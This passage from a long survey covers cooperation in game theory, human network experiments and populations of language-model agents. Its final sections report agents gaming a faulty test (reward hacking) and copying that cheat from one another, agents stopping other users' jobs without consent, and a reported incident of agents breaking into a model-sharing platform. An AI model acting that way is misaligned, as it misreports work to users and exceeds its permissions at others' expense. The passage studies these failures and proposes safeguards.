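
Most of these results assume that errors are very rare. In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) examined what happens when errors are common. In their model, a joint project succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate and never succeeds otherwise. Partners see each other's past successes and failures but not the actions that led to them.

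The best rule they found is a tolerant form of contagion, in which a failure turns a cooperator into a permanent defector only with some probability. It is the best among equilibria where partners never settle for a stable outcome that is worse for both. If players stay in the population long enough, the share of cooperators is

μ = (1 + g)/2 + √[((1 + g)/2)² − g/p],

and the average payoff is μ², because both partners have to be cooperators. If p is below 4g/(1 + g)², no cooperation is possible. A fixed pair can reach 1 − g(1 − p)/p. The table gives average payoffs for projects that succeed nine times out of ten when both partners cooperate. Full cooperation without harm from failures would give 1.

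| Gain from cheating (g) | Fixed pair | Community | Community that can avoid bad partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.87 |

Only the partners' own bad luck can end cooperation in a fixed pair, but a player in a community may also meet someone who became a defector after earlier bad luck. Their project then fails, the failure goes on the player's record, and she may become a defector too. A larger gain from cheating requires harsher punishment of failures, which makes defection spread more. At g = 0.5 the community still achieves more than two thirds of the full payoff, but just above g = 0.52 cooperation collapses completely.

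Avoidance prevents the spread because a meeting that never takes place leaves no failure on anyone's record. Some loss remains, since two players can cooperate only if neither has been unlucky before. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that if the temptation to cheat grows faster than the value of cooperation as stakes rise, communities are best suited to low-stakes exchanges, such as giving advice or recommending someone for a job. They add that the gap between communities and fixed pairs can close when g is small, but only if two players with bad records defect against each other even though cooperating would be stable and better for both.

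## Experiments with people on networks

The strangers in Kandori's model consider the future consequences of cheating, whereas players in most network models copy neighbours who have done well. Experimenters have tested two predictions of the network models by paying people to play against their neighbours on computers. The first is that cooperation lasts on a fixed network if the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c exceeds the number of neighbours each player has, k. The second is that a network with hubs supports more cooperation than one where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

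Some experiments use games without a single benefit and cost. For these, the condition that Tarnita and colleagues proved supplies a number to use in place of b/c:

Q = (R + T − S − P)/(T + P − R − S).

In the donation game, Q equals b/c. On a large network where everyone has k neighbours, the first prediction becomes Q > k.

### A lattice and a network with hubs

In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) report an experiment from December 2011 with 1,229 students aged 17 and 18, who logged in from 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragón. They placed 625 students on a lattice with four neighbours each and the other 604 on a network where students had between 2 and 16 neighbours. In each round, a student chose one action towards all her neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, a defector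 earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. Q is therefore 17/3, or 5.67, which is higher than both the number of neighbours on the lattice and the average of about three on the other network.

The students kept the same neighbours for 51 rounds, then played another 59 in which everyone moved to a new position each round. On both fixed networks, cooperation started at around 60 per cent, fell quickly to about 40 per cent, then slowly to about 30 per cent. The table shows the average share of rounds in which a student cooperated. The figures come from *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), which compared the students with language models.

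| | Fixed neighbours | Reshuffled neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Network with hubs | 0.41 | 0.32 |

The first prediction failed, since cooperation declined on both fixed networks. Students cooperated about 8 percentage points more with fixed neighbours than with reshuffled ones, but the reshuffled rounds always came second, when the students had more experience. An earlier experiment shows how much experience can matter. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010), 169 students in Madrid played a game with the same payoff ratios on a lattice with eight neighbours each. They played with fixed neighbours, then with reshuffled ones, then with fixed ones again. Cooperation started above 50 per cent in the first part but at 32 per cent in the third.

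On the second prediction, cooperation in the two Aragón networks differed by only about 4 points. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute this to slightly different starting levels and call the two distributions of behaviour statistically indistinguishable. Their test doesn't establish this, because it compared the heights of the bars in two histograms, each with fewer than 30 bars, rather than the students themselves. If the students had acted independently, the difference would be about four standard errors. But neighbours influenced one another, and there was only one network of each kind, so whether hubs caused the difference cannot be determined from the data. There was no sign of the large effect that simulations had predicted.

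The experiment was also a weak test of that effect. Its largest hub had 16 neighbours, and the researchers' distribution implies that fewer than 20 students had ten or more. Students didn't see the hubs' full income. The software divided each neighbour's earnings by that neighbour's number of connections, then multiplied the result by the viewer's own number. A student with two neighbours would therefore see a hub that earned 56 units from 16 neighbours as having earned 7. In theory, hubs help cooperation mainly when players compare total earnings, which these students could not do.

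### Cooperation on small rings

Rand, Nowak and colleagues got a different result in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014). They arranged people in rings, where each person's neighbours were the nearest one, two or three people on either side. A cooperator paid 10 units per neighbour, and each neighbour received b.

In the laboratory, 109 people recruited at Yale played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with b/c = 6. Each group was arranged in a ring, so each person had two neighbours. Cooperation remained high when positions were fixed but declined when the researchers reshuffled them every round. Each person took part in only one condition, so the order of the conditions cannot explain the difference.

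Another 1,163 people played online for 15 rounds, in groups of about 24. Rand and colleagues set b/c and k each to 2, 4 or 6 and tested all nine combinations. In the three combinations where b/c exceeded k, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game. In the other six, including those where b/c equalled k, it kept falling. When b/c exceeded k, the share of cooperators was 14 percentage points higher among a cooperator's neighbours than among a defector's. Cooperators did not cluster in this way in the other combinations, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators there.

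The second half of the online game lasted only seven rounds, a short time to detect a decline. Over all 15 rounds, cooperation fell even when b/c exceeded k, though about half as fast as in the other combinations.

### Comparing the experiments

Rand and colleagues point out that in most earlier experiments that found no effect of fixed networks, the ratio was below the number of neighbours. In the Madrid experiment, for example, Q was 5.67 and everyone had eight neighbours. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) used b/c = 3 and four neighbours. They found no significant difference between fixed and reshuffled groups, although different people played in each.

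In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) then chose payoffs that met Rand and colleagues' condition, with b/c = 5 and four neighbours. Cooperation among their 144 participants still fell from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent within ten rounds, and defectors earned more than cooperators. They concluded that the condition doesn't predict how people behave.

However, b/c > k is an approximation for large networks, and their groups had only 16 people. The exact threshold is (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), which is 7 here. The next table applies this formula to the experiments where everyone had the same number of neighbours.

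| Experiment | Players per group | Neighbours | Exact threshold | Ratio used | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 7 | 3 | Fell |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 8.7 | 5.67 | Fell |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 7 | 5 | Fell |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 4.04 | 5.67 | Fell |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | About 8 | 2 | 3 | 6 | Stable |
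| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 2 | 2.2 | 4 or 6 | Levelled off |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 4 | 5.5 | 6 | Levelled off |

Rand and colleagues analysed the last two rows together. Only the lattice in Aragón contradicts the exact condition. Rand and colleagues note that it was a single group, so its hundreds of students count as one independent observation. They also suggest that the teenagers may have experimented more than their own participants did.

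The data on switching are consistent with this suggestion. In Rand and colleagues' online groups with b/c above k, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection only 5.1 per cent of the time. In the other groups on fixed rings, they did so 14.1 per cent of the time. Under the rule that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues fitted to the students on the lattice, the figure is about 42 per cent. Clusters cannot last if people inside them defect so often. Rand and colleagues calculate that, at a switching rate of 5.1 per cent, a large network needs a b/c ratio of 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four. Their successful combinations exceeded these ratios.

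Ordinary reciprocity could also explain the stable cooperation on the rings. Reshuffling breaks up clusters, but it also prevents people from rewarding or punishing the same neighbours later. Rand and colleagues reply that neighbours also stayed the same in the combinations where cooperation did not last. They also found that whether b/c exceeded k mattered even after they controlled for b/c itself. But reciprocity is easier with fewer neighbours, because a person who must choose one action for everyone cannot punish a defector without also hurting the cooperators around her. The experiments therefore support the prediction that few neighbours and large benefits help cooperation to last, but they do not show that it lasts for the reason given by the theory.

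### How people change strategy

That reason depends on players copying successful neighbours. Traulsen and colleagues tested this with 400 students in groups of 16. At the start, 62 per cent of choices matched the action of the highest scorer a student could see, including herself. With only two actions available, a random choice would match about half the time, so the 38 per cent that did not match imply that about 76 per cent of choices were effectively random.

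Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who at first chose at random this often, then about 4 per cent less often each round, and who otherwise copied the highest scorer. The simulations reproduced the average level of cooperation, and keeping neighbours fixed made almost no difference to it. However, the students were more likely to switch to a neighbour's action the further her earnings exceeded their own, and this response was strong enough that results for weak selection may not apply.

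Grujić and colleagues found even less evidence of copying in Madrid. More than 70 per cent of choices matched those of the highest scorer, but the figure was about the same when the researchers randomly reassigned the students' sequences of choices to other positions on the lattice. When asked afterwards, no student said they had copied the most successful neighbour.

A student's own choice in the previous round and the number of neighbours who had cooperated in it predicted what she did next. Grujić and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. In the first part of their experiment, they classified 125 of the 169 students as conditional cooperators, 41 as people who always or mostly defected, and 3 as people who always or mostly cooperated. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern in Aragón. The table gives the probability of cooperating in the next round according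 to their fitted rule for the lattice.

| Student's last move | If no neighbour cooperated | If all neighbours cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 46% | 58% |
| Defected | 35% | 20% |

Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if their neighbours cooperated too. Those who had just defected were less likely to switch back to cooperating when their neighbours cooperated, as if taking advantage of them.

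This rule explains why the shape of the network made so little difference. If a share c of the population cooperates and there is little clustering, cooperation is steady when

c = c(0.457 + 0.122c) + (1 − c)(0.350 − 0.149c).

The solution is c = 0.37, the same as the average observed on the lattice. Some agreement is expected, because the rule comes from the same students. But the number of neighbours does not appear in the equation, so a population that follows this rule cooperates about equally often on any network. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) made this prediction from earlier experiments, before the results from Aragón were published.

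The equation doesn't explain the slow decline in cooperation during the game. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues think some conditional cooperators gradually turned into defectors. Other rules may also fit the data. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) explains the same experiment by assuming that players weigh their own interests against conforming to those around them.

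Conditional cooperation also weakens clusters at their borders. In Nowak and May's simulations, a cooperator beside a defector keeps cooperating because the cooperators behind it earn more. People in that position may stop cooperating because they see a neighbour exploiting them. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), people could move around a grid with empty sites. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because those at the border stopped tolerating defectors. Choosing partners directly works better. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) found that cooperation lasted when people could frequently drop defectors and form links with cooperators.

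### What happens to hubs when people ignore earnings

Hubs spread cooperation in the simulations because players compare earnings. Under moody conditional cooperation, a hub's income has no effect on its neighbours. If a student has two neighbours and one is a hub, the hub counts as half of her neighbourhood, as any other neighbour would. According to the rule fitted to the network with hubs, a hub that cooperates instead of defecting raises her chance of cooperating by about 6 percentage points if she has just cooperated, and lowers it by about 1 point if she has just defected. A hub can influence more people than other players do, but its influence on each of them is weak and doesn't grow with its success. A defecting hub that loses its income has no particular reason to change either.

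Experiments differ on whether people ignore their neighbours' earnings. *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014) found no significant evidence of payoff-based copying in three experiments on lattices, while moody conditional cooperation fitted all three. Grujić and Lenaerts tested the question more directly by showing neighbours' earnings to 80 participants and hiding them from the other 64. Those who saw earnings were more likely to copy a higher-earning neighbour, especially when the difference was large. They also cooperated slightly less. Defectors usually earned more, so participants who copied a higher-earning neighbour were often copying a defector.

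Copying could have a different effect if the most successful neighbour were a cooperating hub. The students in Aragón could not respond to such a hub's success, because the software hid the income the hub earned from having more neighbours. Their experiment therefore did not test whether hubs promote cooperation when people can see one another's total earnings.

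## What the results imply for populations of learning machines

Software agents are programs that act for a user with little supervision, and they already share code, budgets and calendars. Their designers control much of what the experimenters in Aragón controlled, including whom each agent meets and what it sees of the others. The theory applies to these agents if successful behaviour spreads, an agent's place in the network affects that spread, and random changes are independent of one another.

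### Matching the ingredients

The ingredients of a population model have counterparts at two levels.

| Ingredient | Inside one learning program | Among many agents |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies | Actions the program can take | Language models, prompts, written strategies |
| Share of a strategy | Probability of the action | Number of agents using it |
| Who meets whom | Partners met during training | Agents that share a task, a budget or a record |
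| Update rule | The learning rule | Users switch models; agents copy what they read |
| Strength of selection | How strongly the rule favours higher payoffs | How closely those choices follow success |
| Mutation | Exploration of other actions | New models, changed prompts, errors |

The middle column largely follows *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), which matches terms from game theory with terms from reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards. The right-hand column applies even if the agents don't learn. A language model's weights, the numbers set in training, usually stay fixed while people use it, but the population still changes when users replace one model with another.

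### From trial and error to the replicator equation

The link between learning and evolution is clearest for Cross learning, one of the oldest reinforcement rules. A learner cooperates with probability x. After each round it receives a payoff u between 0 and 1, and the action it has just used becomes more likely, by an amount that depends on u and a step size α:

- after cooperating, x rises by αu(1 − x);
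- after defecting, x falls by αux.

The first case occurs with probability x and the second with probability 1 − x. If u_C and u_D are the average payoffs from cooperating and defecting, the average change in x is

x · αu_C(1 − x) − (1 − x) · αu_D x = αx(1 − x)(u_C − u_D).

This is the replicator equation for two strategies, multiplied by α. *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) proved that the learner's path approaches a solution of that equation as the steps become smaller and more numerous. In that limit, a single program with nobody to copy behaves like a very large population, with its probabilities of choosing each strategy in place of population shares.

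Adding 1 to each payoff and dividing by 4 puts the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 on the required scale. Defecting then yields 0.25 more than cooperating. If a learner with α = 0.01 cooperates half the time at first, it cooperates 10 per cent of the time after about 900 rounds. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) finds the same drift to defection in a large population of such learners.

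With larger steps, chance can lead a learner to settle on an inferior action, because Cross learning strengthens whatever action the learner has just used and stops changing its behaviour once one action has probability 1. Ianni (2011) notes that such a learner need not end up at a Nash equilibrium, even a strict one, where every other action has a lower payoff. By an approximate calculation, a learner that starts at x = 0.5 and always meets cooperators ends up always cooperating about 4 per cent of the time if α = 0.1, and less than one time in a billion if α = 0.01. A large step size therefore has much the same effect as a small population in the Moran process.

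Exploration has the role of mutation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied learners that receive a bonus of strength η for keeping their choices varied. If z is the logarithm of x/(1 − x) and D is the difference in value between cooperating and defecting, then

dz/dt = D − ηz.

In the one-shot donation game D is −c, so z settles at −c/η and the learner cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^(c/η)). With c = 1 and η = 0.2, that probability is 0.7 per cent, whatever the benefit. As with mutation in Kandori and colleagues' model, exploration alone produces only a few cooperators when defection is dominant. But Geng and colleagues found that when defection also damages the environment, a moderate amount of exploration can lead learners to cooperation from any starting point, provided they give enough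 weight to future payoffs.

Learners that keep exploring can also settle on the safer of two stable outcomes. In Garrido-Merchán's stag hunt, hunting hare always pays 3, while hunting stag pays 4 with a partner and 1 alone. Two players take turns revising their choices under the log-linear rule. Both hunt hare 43 per cent of the time when their choices are very noisy, 85 per cent when they are less noisy and 99.995 per cent when mistakes are rare. Garrido-Merchán points out that more data or a larger network would not change this outcome, because the learners are working as intended.

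Several features of modern systems make the replicator equation a less accurate model of them. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare three processes that all approach the equation as their steps shrink. With steps of ordinary size, the three can behave very differently, even in symmetric games with two strategies. In deep learning, the same weights govern behaviour in many situations, so a reward in one task can change what the system does in others, whereas the simple equation treats each game separately.

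The equation fits deployed language models least well. They may respond to the text they receive without any payoff changing their weights, so experiments are needed to find out whether successful behaviour spreads among them.

### Does success spread among language models?

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. A Moran process then selected among 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes, until only one attitude remained. Zúñiga Bolívar ran this process 500 times per condition. In the noisy conditions, each move had a 10 per cent chance of changing to its opposite.

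| Starting population | Noise | Runs won by aggressive agents, across the 12 combinations | Expected if attitude made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of each attitude | None | 2–27% | 33% |
| 4 of each attitude | 10% | 14–40% | 33% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 of each other attitude | None | 12–65% | 67% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 of each other attitude | 10% | 52–77% | 67% |

In the first row, cooperative agents won most often in ten combinations and neutral agents in the other two. This is largely because, under the plainest prompt, every model's cooperative strategies earned more than its aggressive ones against both cooperative and aggressive opponents, so choosing between these attitudes was no longer a dilemma. Noise helped aggressive agents in every combination when the attitudes started out equally common, which fits the earlier finding that mistakes damage strict reciprocity.

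The study measures how well the strategies perform when the models write them to order, not how often the models would choose to cooperate. Results from other selection experiments differ on which models do best. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that Vallinder and Hughes found Claude the most cooperative and GPT the least when they tested older models in a donation game with reputations, whereas GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four newer models. In a further study with hundreds of agents, Willis and co-authors found that newer models made outcomes worse for the group.

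Selection can also favour different models in small and large populations. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five production models play a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. Within a group, whoever contributes less always ends up with more, unless the catastrophe is certain.

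Huynh and colleagues used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread through pairwise comparison with rare mutation. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its partners. At p = 0.9, groups of selected models reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for groups of models picked at random. When 30 agents were randomly divided into groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its fair share. The favoured model changed when the population reached seven or eight agents. Contributors in a single-group population help all their competitors equally, and TFT faces the same difficulty in very small populations.

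In both studies, a program rather than the agents did the copying. The agents in Huynh and colleagues' games responded weakly to their own incentives. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even when the risk was zero and contributing could only cost them money. When told that only their own final payoff mattered, two of those four nearly stopped contributing at zero risk, and a third contributed much less. Outside the laboratory, users and developers do most of the selecting, so the behaviour they reward spreads, whether or not it benefits the agents' partners.

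### Language models on networks

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues placed language models in the same networks as the students in Aragón, with the same payoffs. They first compared nine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on the lattice and found that levels of cooperation differed widely. They then used Llama 4, the closest match to the students, for all the networks.

| Network | Average cooperation, students | Average cooperation, Llama 4 | Spread between individuals, students | Spread between individuals, Llama 4 |
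|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Network with hubs, fixed | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Network with hubs, reshuffled | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

The spread is the standard deviation of how often each individual cooperated. As with the students, hubs made little difference on the fixed networks. Keeping the same neighbours raised Llama 4's cooperation on the lattice but lowered it on the network with hubs, so fixed ties brought no consistent benefit. The researchers chose this model because it resembled the students on the lattice, so the similar averages there are weak evidence that language models behave like people.

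The small spread on the fixed lattice is more informative. If every agent had cooperated with the same probability in each of the 51 rounds, chance would have produced a spread of about 0.06. The spread among Llama 4's agents was barely larger, whereas some students cooperated far more often than others. On the lattice, the relation between neighbours' cooperation and an agent's next move after defecting also ran in the opposite direction from the students'.

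Hubs mattered much more in *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025). Qiu gave 50 agents, all running a small Llama model, personality descriptions based on the Myers-Briggs types. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a scale-free network and could treat each neighbour differently. When personalities were assigned at random, the cooperation rate was 43.8 per cent. It was 67.5 per cent when the five best-connected agents were described as sociable and considerate, and 28.0 per cent when they were described as commanding strategists.

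This effect differs from the one in Santos and colleagues' simulations, where neighbours copied high-earning hubs, because Qiu's agents kept their personalities throughout. Qiu counted a link as cooperative only if both agents cooperated, so a defecting hub lowered the cooperation rate on all its links even if nobody imitated it. By the standard formula for this type of network, five hubs are at one end of roughly 40 per cent of the links, so the hubs' own choices could account for much of the difference.

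Qiu also compared networks on which personalities were equally mixed. After 100 rounds, the cooperation rate was 52 per cent on a regular network, 47 per cent on a scale-free one and 44 per cent on one with many random shortcuts. This order is consistent with the idea that clusters protect cooperators, but the differences are modest. Removing information about what neighbours had done lowered cooperation from about 45 to 25 per cent.

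### Cheating that spreads from neighbour to neighbour

Agents can copy each other without comparing payoffs if they read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid told the agents not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

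Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

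Copying cannot explain all of this cheating, because the planted cheat had only six neighbours and about 21 of the remaining agents in each network (11 per cent) cheated. Some agents seem to have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest failures, and none did when they saw no earlier work. Cheating reached 34 per cent of agents in randomly linked networks and 26 per cent in clustered ones, but the network experiment was too small to establish whether clustering slows the spread.

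Other experiments in the series randomly varied what agents saw, so they give stronger evidence of copying. For the OpenAI model that Vaid used most, adding one accepted cheat to a team's record raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent. Unlike TFT among defectors, cheating faced no invasion barrier here, since a single example was enough to increase it. The effect depended on the model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

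The pattern resembles Kandori's contagion, but nothing in it deters the first cheat, because a cheating agent lost nothing when others copied it.

### When copies change together

Kandori and colleagues assumed that players change independently, but an update or a shared misreading can change all copies of one language model at once. The following figures are calculations from the dormitory model, not experimental results.

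In a population of ten agents with the original payoffs, four users of the better system are enough for it to spread. In this example, the agents belong to groups whose members always change together, and each group has a 10 per cent chance of changing at random in each period.

| Agents that change together | Events to leave the worse outcome | Average wait | Events to leave the better outcome | Average wait | Time at the better outcome |
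|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 78 periods | 7 | about 110,000 periods | 99.9% |
| Five pairs | 2 | 12 periods | 4 | about 2,200 periods | 99.4% |
| Two groups of five | 1 | 5 periods | 2 | 100 periods | 95% |
| One group of ten | 1 | 10 periods | 1 | 10 periods | 50% |

With two groups of five agents, one event moves five agents to the better system, which is enough for it to spread. One event in the other direction leaves five agents still using the better system, so it takes two events to displace it. With a single group of ten, one event is enough to switch the population either way, so the selection effect disappears. Making events rarer does not restore the effect, because it lengthens the wait for a switch equally in both directions.

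This can happen even if some agents are outside the groups. If seven of the ten agents run the same model and change together, their change alone can move the population out of either outcome, and the population again spends half its time at each. In a large population with these payoffs, about two thirds of the agents would have to run the same model for this to happen.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives experimental evidence that identical inputs can lead to correlated choices. Groups of nine agents had to divide themselves between resources to complete up to eight jobs. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number in their prompts, and in others each saw a different one. Both conditions used the same set of numbers overall.

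When agents in a group had different numbers, groups running the models Sol and Gemini each completed 7.25 jobs on average, compared with 5.12 and 5.50 respectively when the agents shared a number. The overall share of agents choosing each resource hardly changed, so the gain came from agents in the same group making different choices. Different numbers did not help a third model, Haiku, whose agents all chose the same resource in every condition.

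### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Groups can also fail when no agent gains from defecting. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one agent coordinating for all users with teams that had a separate agent for each user. They tested five models in 77 scenarios, where users competed for a computing budget, places in a queue of software changes, clinic appointments or a say in a group order. The table gives results for two Claude models in three of these settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The agents in these teams could exchange messages.

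| Setting | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Team, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Team, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue of software changes | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, coordinators fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did. Without messages, teams sharing a computing budget reached only 7 and 2 per cent of the optimum. But more communication did not always help. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81 per cent) than with them (70 per cent).

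As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents placing a group order often completed it before reading a message that was already waiting for them. These failures differ from giving in to the temptation to defect in a donation game.

Simple remedies worked in particular settings. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams rose to 95 per cent, above the coordinator, when instructed to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. When Paliskara and colleagues reran group-order episodes that Opus 5 teams had failed, the teams succeeded in 73 per cent of them if the agent could not check out until it had read its messages, compared with 46 per cent if nothing changed.

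A group of agents can still score higher while harming individual users. In the computing task, agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than those without it.

### Cooperation against users' interests

The payoffs in a donation game include only effects on the players. Suppose each act of help between two agents also harms an outsider by an amount h. If h is larger than b − c, every such act makes people and agents worse off in total, but the thresholds for cooperation stay the same because they do not include h. Repeated meetings, strong ties and reliable reputations would then sustain collusion as effectively as useful teamwork.

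In a mild example, Vaid's agents helped other agents pass the test by sharing a working cheat, while the user received code written to satisfy a faulty check. Paliskara and colleagues point to more serious incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 agents joined the attack. A designer therefore has to decide which agents should cooperate, and on what, before making cooperation easier.

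### What a designer can choose

**Number of ties (inferred).** The rule b/c > k suggests giving each agent a few strong ties, but it assumes agents copy successful neighbours under a suitable update rule. None of the experiments above varied the number of neighbours and the benefit-to-cost ratio together. Paliskara and colleagues' comparison of team sizes supports small teams, but for a different reason, since a larger share of the agents in a small team take part.

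**Who copies whom (partly tested).** Huynh and colleagues' calculation suggests comparing agents across many groups, not only with their own partners, because replacing the lowest earner in each group would tend to remove the agents that contribute most. A designer can also reward whole groups. Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment by Luis Celiktemel and co-authors in which prompts evolved towards defection under individual selection but remained cooperative under selection between groups.

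**Persistent identity (inferred).** Reciprocity and reputation require agents to keep a recognisable identity, but an operator can restart an agent under a new name or run a thousand copies. Attaching each agent's record to its operator's account would make a bad reputation harder to escape. But a persistent identity helps only if agents respond to each other's past behaviour. When Qiu removed the history of play between each pair, cooperation stayed at about 49 per cent, so those agents apparently relied little on reciprocity.

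**Records (tested in part).** According to the theory of community enforcement, records should show what both partners did, but agents that imitate what they read can learn to cheat from a detailed record. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

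A record could instead give the verdict and leave out the code. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats stops the spread. Early warnings already have experimental support. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after two. But once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

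**Diversity of models (inferred, with a tested drawback).** The dormitory calculation favours several models with independent faults over one dominant model. Two products built on the same model may count as one. A model that resists copying, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's tests, might also slow the spread of cheating through a mixed network, although Vaid did not test one.

However, mixing models can disrupt coordination. In Huynh and colleagues' game, groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B, which usually stopped contributing in the last round, replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups reached it. Giving agents different prompts or private random numbers can make their choices less alike without adding a model that follows a different rule, but it would not protect a population from a fault that all copies share.
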